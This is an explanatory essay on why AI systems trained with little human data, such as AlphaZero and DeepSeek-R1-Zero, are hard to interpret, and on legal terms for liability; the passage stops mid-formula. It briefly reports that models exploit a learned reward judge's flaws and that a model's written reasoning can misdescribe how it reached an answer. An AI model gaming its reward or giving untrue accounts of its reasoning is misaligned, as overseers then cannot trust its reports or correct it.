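# Why AI systems that learn without human knowledge are hard to explain, and who answers for them in law

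## What human input contributes to explaining an AI system

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn mainly by trial and error, with few of the rules, examples and judgements that people used to supply. These systems can perform very well, but the people who build them may still struggle to explain their behaviour. This matters in law as well as in research, because when a machine causes harm, lawyers usually begin by asking why it happened and whose decision led to it. A system that worked out its own methods gives them less information for answering those questions than one that follows instructions.

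Early AI systems took little extra work to explain. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as if-then rules. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, calls such systems naturally understandable to developers and users because they modelled the way people decide. This slightly overstates the case, since most readers can't follow a program with thousands of interacting rules. Yampolskiy also notes that any neural network could in principle be converted into a giant tree of "if" statements, which people could read without understanding. The old rules were useful for explanation because a person had written each one for a reason and could say what it was.

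### Learning from examples and learning from a score

Most current AI systems are *neural networks*. A neural network is a long calculation that turns one set of numbers (the pixels of a photograph, the details of a loan application) into another (a diagnosis, a decision). It consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results together with one more adjustable number b, and passes on the total. In a common design it replaces negative totals with zero:

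output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights, in a process called *training*. The weights start out random. The algorithm runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts each weight in that direction. It repeats this a very large number of times. Afterward, an engineer can look up every weight and know exactly what arithmetic the machine performs, but may have no idea what any particular weight is for.

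That kind of training needs a desired output for each example, but *reinforcement learning* does not. The system tries something, its environment responds, and a number called the *reward* measures how well it did. The algorithm then makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Somebody still has to decide what counts as success. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes the method in plain terms, with the person who trains the model setting the reward.

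The system acts to increase its total reward over a whole run, so a single step may contribute to later success even if it brings no immediate benefit or does damage in the short term (Silver and Sutton, 2025, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*). This makes individual steps hard to explain. If a chess program gave up a pawn on move 20, the best available explanation may be that positions like the resulting one tended to end in wins over millions of practice games.

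Those practice games need not involve people. In *self-play*, the system plays against copies of itself and learns from the results, so it produces its own training data and its opponents improve as it does. Researchers have used self-play to train systems for backgammon, poker and Stratego. The most famous example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go given only the rules.

### Degrees of human input

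There are several degrees of human input between the expert system and AlphaZero, ranging from input that determines what the system will do to input that only gives it a medium to work in.

| What people supply | Example | What a person can point to when asked "why did it do that?" |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | A lender's program refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income | The rule, and whoever wrote it |
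| Chosen features | A formula scores applicants on income, debts and years in work | The short list of facts that could have mattered and, in a simple formula, how much each one counted |
| Labels | A network sorts photographs of moles after dermatologists have marked thousands as harmless or cancerous | The standard the doctors applied, and similar photographs they marked |
| Examples to imitate | A driving program copies recordings of human drivers | What drivers did in similar traffic, and why drivers do that |
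| Human ratings | An expert compares two pieces of advice from a health assistant and picks the better | What the raters liked, and the instructions they worked from |
| Human language | A language model writes out its working before it answers | A written reason that anyone can read, though it may not match the calculation |

Most real systems mix these. A typical chatbot has learned from human text, from model answers to imitate and from ratings.

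The kind of explanation people can give depends on what they contributed to the system. When a system uses hand-written rules, or a simple formula over a few chosen features, a person can give the reason for a particular output. Once people supply only labels or less, they can mostly explain just where the behaviour came from. For example, dermatologists can say what a dangerous mole looks like, but somebody has to examine the network to find out whether it relies on the same signs or on the ruler that doctors tend to lay beside a suspicious mole before photographing it. Researchers call that work *interpretability*, which is the study of what a trained model computes internally and how far people can state it in terms they understand.

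Even when a system has none of the six kinds of input, people still choose the reward, build the environment and decide when to stop. Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. One of their main examples, AlphaProof, also combines the two. This Google DeepMind program, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. Independence from human input is therefore a matter of degree, and it helps to ask which inputs a given system lacks.

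### Why people cannot explain a system

Many AI systems are hard to understand for reasons unrelated to how they learned. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale of learned computation. COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, is an example of secrecy because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered the program in *State v. Loomis* (2016). *The Problem of Opacity* (2020), a legal paper, begins by discussing that case. Lack of technical skill is a more ordinary source of opacity, since most people cannot read code.

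AI systems that teach themselves are opaque because their calculations are so large that even their developers cannot follow them. A court order can force the disclosure of secret information, and an expert witness can explain code to a judge who cannot program, but neither does much to solve this problem.

Burrell's own example shows that a network can be hard to explain even when people have contributed to its training. She examined a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits, trained on images that people had labelled. The network did not break a digit into bars, loops and diagonals as a person might, and the patterns in its inner units corresponded to nothing a reader would name. The labels supplied the right answers but did not specify how the network should reach them. So if less human input makes a system harder to explain, it adds to a difficulty that networks trained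 on human labels already have.

An output is *unexplainable* when nobody can accurately say why the system produced it, and *incomprehensible* when an accurate account exists but people cannot follow it. Chess provides an example of incomprehensibility that involves no learning. Computers have exhaustively calculated every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of those positions the shortest forced win takes nearly 550 moves. This account is complete and correct, but grandmasters can make little of it. A printout of a network's weights, by contrast, hardly counts as an account of why, since it repeats the calculation without identifying what in the input made the difference.

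Yampolskiy uses "unexplainability" more broadly, for any decision that has no explanation both fully accurate and comprehensible. His example is a network that approves or refuses loans based on a hundred facts about the applicant. An applicant given all hundred facts and their weights would learn nothing useful. An explanation that gave only the top one or two would be readable but inaccurate, because the other facts also contributed and the decision might have gone the other way without them. Researchers call a short version like this a *post hoc explanation* when a separate method produces it after the decision, and it may not match what the system computed.

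Yampolskiy then tries to turn the example into a proof. He argues that a useful explanation is a compressed version of the model that keeps everything relevant, and that no method can compress everything without loss, because there are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that some strings resist compression, not that the workings of a trained network are among them. A network that does well on cases outside its training data has presumably learned regularities that a shorter description might capture. A refused applicant also mostly wants to know what would have had to be different to get the loan, and an answer to that can leave out nearly all of the model. The loan example is more convincing than the proof, because short explanations do omit things, and occasionally they omit the factor that decided the case.

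### The argument for leaving human data behind

If human input helps explain AI systems, developers need a reason to give it up. Silver, formerly head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Sutton, a pioneer of the method, offer several.

The simplest reason to move beyond human data is that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the data good enough to improve a strong system. Silver and Sutton's deeper objection is that human data limits what a system can discover. A system that imitates people can reproduce what they know, but a new theorem or material is by definition absent from the existing record. Human ratings have the same defect, because a system that learns to please an expert cannot discover strategies the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton instead want "grounded" rewards, which come from the world itself, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured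 carbon dioxide for a program that works on global warming.

Silver and Sutton extend the argument to reasoning. They write that human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought and that more efficient ones "surely exist". A system that imitates human reasoning also inherits its mistakes. One trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have treated a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have reasoned like Newton. People got past each stage by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think machines must do the same.

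The point about raters matters more for explanation than Silver and Sutton bring out. Removing expert raters is meant to let the system find behaviour they would have marked down. When it does, the people best placed to explain that behaviour are the ones who would have called it a mistake. They may come to understand it later, as Silver and Sutton note that AlphaZero's new strategies changed how humans play chess and Go. But the system performs better and is harder to explain at first for the same reason, so engineers cannot simply remove the difficulty and keep the gain.

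Silver and Sutton propose keeping such systems under control by having a second neural network set the reward. A user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness", and this network turns it into a reward by combining heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback then corrects the network over time. Silver and Sutton consider this safer because people can repair a bad reward before it does much damage, and they may be right. But the reward, the one part of a self-taught system that a person could still point to, becomes the output of another network that somebody may have to explain.

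They address interpretability in one sentence, warning that moving away from human data and human modes of thinking "may also make future ...". They offer no experiment or argument for this, so it is an informed guess by two people who favour the change anyway. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) had earlier argued the converse, that the growing supply of freely available data would make machines less alien because so much of it records how people deal with the world. If that is right, taking the data away should make them more alien again.

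Investors are funding the attempt. Silver left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, which Kahn reports was Europe's largest seed investment ever. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund and one of the investors, is also giving the company access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June the company chose Google Cloud to supply it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes its goal as building agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us". This funding doesn't show that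 the approach will work, but it does make the interpretability warning a practical concern.

### Three things "harder to interpret" could mean

One can read the warning in three ways, and evidence for one reading may say nothing about the others.

The internals of an AI system that learns without human knowledge may not match human concepts. A chess player, for example, thinks about the safety of the king. A program that has never seen a human game might have arrived at the same idea, or it might divide up the board in a way that no player has a word for. Researchers can test this with a *probe*, a small model that they train to predict a given concept from the larger model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, that activity contains information about the concept, but it takes further work to establish whether the larger model uses the information to choose moves.

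A different reading concerns the reasons a system states, and applies only to systems that produce text. These are chiefly language models, which often write a *chain of thought* while working toward an answer. That text can be hard to read, which researchers call poor *legibility*, or it can read well but misdescribe what produced the answer. Silver and Sutton, in their remarks about better media for thought, in effect predict unreadable text or no text at all. Untrue reasons are a different problem, because training on human writing equips a model well to produce a plausible reason for anything. People also give untrue reasons. Yampolskiy cites experiments in which patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated made up explanations for actions they had already taken.

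It could also mean that no person can be named as the source of the behaviour. A rule or a label can be traced to the person who wrote it, but nobody at DeepMind thought of AlphaZero's moves. Some philosophers conclude that learning machines open a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and no person can justly be held responsible. That conclusion assumes that only the source of a behaviour can answer for it, which legal systems have never accepted as a general rule. A dog's owner, for example, can be liable for a bite without being the source of the dog's behaviour. Similarly, even if nobody chose the trade that caused a loss, a particular company may have set the self-taught trading program's reward, switched it on and taken the profits.

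In practice, one of the three readings can be true of a system when another is not. For example, a chess engine can have an obvious owner even if its internal workings are nothing like human reasoning. A chatbot trained almost entirely on human writing can still give false reasons for its answers.

### Legal terms

*The Problem of Opacity* notes that judicial decisions give special weight to reasoning, and that in common law countries only the legal basis of a decision binds lower courts. But judges can sometimes decide who pays for an accident without knowing why a machine acted, as might happen if a warehouse robot that taught itself its routes by trial and error ran into a worker.

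*Fault* means a wrongful state of mind or a lack of reasonable care. Under *fault-based liability*, the worker has to prove one or the other, for instance that the warehouse skipped the safety tests. Fault depends partly on *foreseeability*, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm. Courts generally ask about the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, so a company may be surprised by the robot's route and still have had good reason to expect collisions.

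*Causation* is the link between the harm and what the defendant did or supplied. Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without that conduct or product, which is hard to answer when nobody understands how the machine works. *Intent* means aiming at a result or, in many legal systems, acting in the knowledge that it is practically certain to follow. Courts do not attribute a state of mind to a robot, so they must find intent in a person or company.

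*Strict liability* is responsibility for harm without proof of fault. The worker would still have to show the injury and its cause. In a claim against the manufacturer, the worker would normally also have to show a defect in the robot.

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence leaves a point unsettled. In a civil case, it usually lies with the person claiming compensation. Legislators and courts can ease it with a *presumption*, a rule that lets a court treat a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. If a court presumed that the robot was defective, the worker could win without explaining the robot, and the manufacturer would have to explain it instead.

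## AlphaZero: chess and Go learned from the rules alone

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that experts had expected a program of grandmaster strength to be at least another ten years away.

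People mostly remember the match for move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone where neither Lee nor the commentators expected one, and the move turned out to be exceptionally strong. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) still uses it as the main example of machine "knowledge" that people lacked.

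But DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on records of human games to predict strong players' moves, and only then improved it through self-play. The network trained on human games helped DeepMind's engineers explain move 37. It put the chance of a person playing the move at about one in ten thousand, so they could tell that the move came from self-play and search rather than imitation. They had nothing similar to show them why the move was good.

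### How AlphaZero learns

In 2017 DeepMind stopped using human games to train its Go program. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely through self-play, and by the end of the year the company had applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that combines a neural network, which makes quick estimates, with a search that improves on them.

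The network takes a position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for all the network's weights. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

AlphaZero then looks ahead using *Monte Carlo tree search*. It follows one possible line of play from the current position, favouring moves that have a high probability in p, have led to good positions so far and have had few visits. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program averages that estimate into the record of every move along the way. It repeats this several hundred times (800 in DeepMind's later training runs) and calculates the share of lines that began with each move. These shares, written π, are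 usually a better guide than p because the search takes the opponent's replies into account.

To produce training data, the program plays both sides of a game, choosing moves according to π with some randomness so that the games differ. At the end it records the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the *loss*:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

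The term (z − v)² measures how wrong the forecast was. If the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player goes on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. A forecast of −0.9 would give 0.01.

The term −π·log p measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the results of the search. For example, in a position with two legal moves, the search might spend 70% of its visits on one and 30% on the other. If the network gives each move 50%, the term is about 0.69. It reaches its minimum of about 0.61 when the network also gives 70% and 30%. Training therefore pushes the network to produce immediately the probabilities that the search took hundreds of simulations to find. The next search then starts from better estimates and can find even better moves.

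The last term, c‖θ‖², is a small constant c times the sum of the squares of all the weights. It keeps the weights from growing too large, which makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of particular games.

This formula uses no human moves. The rules determine z, and the program generates π itself. By contrast, Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program of the time, scored positions with features that people had written down, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results, so anyone could look up which features had lowered a position's score. AlphaZero's network outputs a single number with no such breakdown.

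DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to train the networks. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in under two. It took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. In 100-game matches, the fully trained program beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

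AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its strength therefore depended much more on the network's evaluation of each position, which is the part that is hard to explain.

### What people built in

DeepMind described the method as learning *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disagreed. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognition as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in formats for representing things, built-in knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience, but DeepMind's programmers had supplied quite a lot:

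- They programmed the rules, including the legal moves and the way each game ends.
- They chose how to present the board. In chess, the network receives a separate 8×8 grid for each type of piece on each side, with further grids for facts such as whether a player may still castle.
- They wrote the tree search, and the program did not learn any of it.
- They used *convolution*, a network design that applies the same small pattern detector all over the board, so that a shape learned in one corner doesn't have to be learned again in another.
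- For AlphaGo Zero, they rotated and reflected each Go position to get eight training examples out of one. They left this out of AlphaZero because chess lacks those symmetries.

Marcus adds that a former European Go champion co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper. He also points to an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games, which had no tree search or programmed rules and was therefore closer to a blank slate. He suspects that DeepMind tried this system on Go and that it failed, but he offers no evidence.

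Marcus is right that "blank slate" overstates the case, but the kind of help people gave matters for explanation. Engineers can explain tree search and convolution because people designed them for stated reasons. However, none of the built-in parts contains advice on how to play well. Nobody programmed AlphaZero to value a queen above a pawn or to treat an exposed king as dangerous. If the trained network contains such ideas, it must have learned them through play, although the simplest were easier to learn because the input already separates the pieces by type.

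### Two predictions about the concepts inside

Silver and Sutton gave no evidence for their warning about interpretability, but other researchers had already made two narrower predictions about how the concepts inside a network change as it improves.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a conjecture about how a model's capability affects how easy it is to understand. Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI at the time, and Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. Still more capable models have clearer concepts, as Olah had seen in image networks. He expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human ability,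 and then to reverse as their concepts became "still crisp but now quite alien". The reversal was a guess, and even if it happened, explanation might still be possible, because people might be able to learn a clear but unfamiliar concept.

The other prediction is that capable systems end up with similar concepts however they learn. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared networks by taking an item, such as a photograph, listing the items that each network represents as most similar to it, and measuring how much the lists overlap. Among 78 image networks, those that performed well on more tasks were more like one another. Better language models were also more like image networks, even though the language models had learned from text and the image networks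 from pictures.

Huh and colleagues attribute the similarity between networks partly to the number of tasks each network must handle. Fewer internal arrangements work for a hundred tasks than for one, so networks that can handle a hundred have less room to differ. By this reasoning, AlphaZero should share many concepts with human players, because both have to play the same game well.

Later work has weakened the general claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when there is no real relationship. Larger networks have more dimensions in which chance agreement can occur, and researchers who report the best match between any two layers have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data many times to estimate the score chance alone would produce, then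 corrected for it. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that language models represent their inputs in similar ways but reason from them differently. Untrained models in that study were more alike than trained ones (a similarity of 0.864 against 0.612), so much of the likeness comes from their shared design. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on systems that model the effects of actions, and choosing a chess move depends on modeling those effects.

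AlphaZero is also useful to look at because it never saw a human game. Most of the networks in these comparisons learned from photographs that people took or text that people wrote, so they may resemble each other because they all learned from us. If the convergence view is right, AlphaZero's match with human concepts should improve as it gets stronger and then stay high. On Olah's view, the match should improve and then decline as the program passes the best human players.

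### Probing for human chess concepts

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in the network at many points during a million steps of training. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, was a co-author.

The researchers first needed definitions of chess concepts that a computer could calculate. Some came from Stockfish, whose programmers had already written formulas for things like king safety and *mobility*, which is how freely a side's pieces can move. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They then took positions from 100,000 recorded human games, calculated the value of every concept in each position, and ran the positions through AlphaZero's network.

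For each concept, they trained a probe to predict its value from the activity in one layer of the network. If a is the list of numbers that the layer produces (16,384 of them), the probe is

g(a) = w·a + b

Each probe calculates a weighted sum, as a single unit in a neural network does. Training chooses the weights that minimize prediction error plus a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The researchers kept the probes simple because a powerful one might compute king safety from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then reveal nothing about AlphaZero. They tested each probe on positions left out of its training, and compared the results with those of probes trained on the raw board and on an untrained network.

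The probes found many human concepts in the network. For most of these concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. In the longer first version of the paper, which McGrath and colleagues released in 2021, the probes could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position from 64,000 steps onward. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network looks ahead a little even without the search. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results.

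In a separate test, the researchers tried to reproduce AlphaZero's forecast v using only the difference between the two sides in the number of each type of piece. The implied piece values settled close to those that chess teachers give beginners. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later.

Before seeing any of these results, Kramnik compared games between versions of the program and found much the same order. The version at 16,000 steps misjudged material and lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000. By 64,000 steps the main improvement was in king safety, and that version beat the 32,000-step version 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss. This is useful support for the probe results because Kramnik judged how the program played, while the probes only measured what was in the network.

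Probes did badly on several other concepts, a disproportionate number of which involved pawns. This may be a fault of the method, because there are usually many pawns on the board and a probe with few non-zero weights cannot cover them all. Stockfish's measure of threats matched AlphaZero's activity more and more closely during training, then less closely as AlphaZero became stronger still. Stockfish's measure of material also became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

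Olah's conjecture predicts this pattern, but only a few concepts showed it, and most levelled off without declining. The pattern also has more ordinary explanations. The network may use information about threats in its early layers and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe cannot read. Stockfish's formula for threats is also only one group of programmers' opinion about which threats matter.

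The results support the convergence view better for basic chess knowledge than for how the network uses that knowledge. Most probes reached their best accuracy by about the middle of the network's 20 layers. The researchers also searched for recurring patterns of activity without using any human definitions, and they could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. The successful probes also do not establish whether AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves. McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe may have detected something else that usually occurs with the concept.

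### Openings in human history and in training

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's first moves with several centuries of human chess. They measured the variety of first moves in bits. Always playing the same move would give zero bits, and playing White's 20 possible first moves equally often would give log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits.

The untrained network started at 4.32 bits, since it had no basis for choosing, and fell to 2.86 by the end of training. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone opened by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares, which gives just 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top players had risen to 1.87. The comparison is slightly unfair, because AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner, while the human record mostly covers fairly strong players.

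Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered all 12 of the most popular human openings during self-play and used each of them frequently. But separate training runs could settle on different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, Black has two main replies that modern experts consider about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of more than 85%, and the other two runs gave the second reply more than 85%.

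That split is hard to explain in terms of chess. An expert can say why either reply is sound, but a particular network probably plays one rather than the other only because its training happened to go that way.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The probes could find only ideas that people had already defined. Schut and colleagues looked for the ones people had missed.

They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one noticeably stronger than the other, favoured different moves. These were likely to involve something that the program had learned only near the end of its training. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it had examined and rated as worse. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that it would appear in the network as a direction, meaning a particular weighted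 combination of the numbers in a layer. To find it, they solved

minimise ‖q‖₁ subject to q·aₜ⁺ ≥ q·aₜ⁻ at every step t

Here aₜ⁺ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, aₜ⁻ is its activity at the same step of a worse line, and q is the concept. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse one. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. Minimising ‖q‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in q, favours concepts with only a few non-zero numbers.

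This produced many candidate concepts, many of them already familiar to players or relevant to only one position. Schut and colleagues then checked whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. The teachability test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

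The next filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network, then compared how well the network's activity on each set could reconstruct each concept. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently did better, which removed another 27.1%. This is a reasonable test of whether an idea is missing from recorded human play, but it relies on the network's representation of human games. It might also count an idea as novel when grandmasters know it well but rarely get to use it.

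Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on a different set of three or four. They first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally tried new ones. The researchers never named or described a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

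| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero instead moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square after Black attacked it with a pawn. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved.

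That explains a surprising move well, and a club player could follow it. Explaining what the move has in common with the others that AlphaZero's network groups under the same concept is much harder. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, but admit that their descriptions may not capture it fully. The grandmaster who studied it scored none out of four beforehand and two out of four afterwards. People may therefore learn to apply one of AlphaZero's concepts before anyone can put it into words, which helps a chess player but would be less useful to an expert witness.

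Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is a proof of concept. It had four players and no control group. A second group could have studied ordinary puzzles between the two tests, much as the researchers had trained their student network on random positions. Without such a group, the researchers cannot rule out that the grandmasters improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they had realised the answers would be strange and started looking for strange moves. The researchers think players this experienced look for unobvious moves anyway, which is plausible but untested.

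Schut and colleagues filtered for teachable concepts, so their success with grandmasters is weak evidence about the thousands of patterns they did not select. Other researchers cannot examine those patterns, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. The results also come only from chess, which has centuries of theory and some of the best-prepared students in the world.

Even so, the study counts against the more pessimistic reading of Olah's conjecture. AlphaZero was far stronger than any person, and some of its concepts seem to have been new. But at least a few of them were close enough to human chess that experts began using them after seeing a handful of examples.

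### Conventions that only the program's partners understand

Chess may be an unusually favourable case because it is a contest, so a bad idea eventually loses, whoever thinks of it. Hanabi, by contrast, is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must help one another with a limited supply of clues. A clue can mean whatever the players have come to understand by it.

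*Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* (Kantack, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) reports that leading Hanabi programs often achieve perfect scores when they play with copies of themselves but low scores with people. It attributes this mainly to obscure conventions that develop in self-play. A program may use a clue about one thing to signal something entirely different. Its copies respond correctly because they had the same training, but a human partner has no way of knowing what the clue means.

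The argument for convergence is weak here. It depends on there being only a few good solutions, but a game of signals has many that work equally well, just as traffic can keep to the left or the right. AlphaZero's two replies in the Ruy Lopez are a milder example. When several choices are equally good, studying the task won't reveal which one a self-taught system has settled on or why, so someone has to study that particular system.

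Kantack and colleagues built their own Hanabi program, which chose its actions by rating them on 12 factors that human players had suggested, such as the chance that a card was playable. Anyone could read its strategy from the short list of weights on those factors. It scored higher with human partners than any program in the published research they knew of. But the version they tuned to imitate a person did much worse when it played with copies of itself.

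The program's initial weights were meant to describe how people make decisions in Hanabi, but the researchers had to change them substantially before the program could predict what people did. The players had not been able to say accurately how much each factor mattered to them.

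## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning trained by right answers alone

AlphaZero could only make moves, so researchers had to search its network for signs of what it had learned. A language model can write out its reasoning, so if reinforcement learning makes it reason in ways people find strange, some of the strangeness should appear in the text.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that partly tests this. It learned to solve mathematics and programming problems without worked solutions to imitate during its reinforcement learning. It earned reward only for right answers and for laying out its text in the required format.

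### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from a *base model*, a neural network trained only to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. This first stage of training is called *pretraining*. DeepSeek pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and electronic books, mostly in English and Chinese.

R1-Zero therefore had far more human input than AlphaZero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1* that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and with them a good deal of worked reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

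Developers normally follow pretraining with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates good answers. DeepSeek skipped this stage because Guo and colleagues suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They also point out that written solutions often omit the checking and second thoughts that went into them, so a model that imitates the solutions gets no examples of those steps. Silver and Sutton make a similar case against imitation in general.

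During reinforcement learning, the model received a question and a short instruction to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, software ran the model's code on prepared tests. The reward was a simple sum, with both parts given equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

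The format part of the reward checked only that the reasoning was between the right markers. DeepSeek decided against using a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such a judge's flaws over a long training run. The same problem could affect Silver and Sutton's proposal to have a network set the reward.

### One update in numbers

The training algorithm, *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the results. DeepSeek used 16 answers per question, but four are enough to see how it works. Suppose all four follow the format and their accuracy scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The algorithm gives each answer an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group:

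Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is also 0.5. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The format points make no difference here, because they add the same amount to all four scores and therefore to the mean.

If only one of the four answers had been right, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer would have had an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58 each, so the model learns more from a rare success. It learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, since all the answers in the group get the same reward.

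The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to increase the group's average value of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

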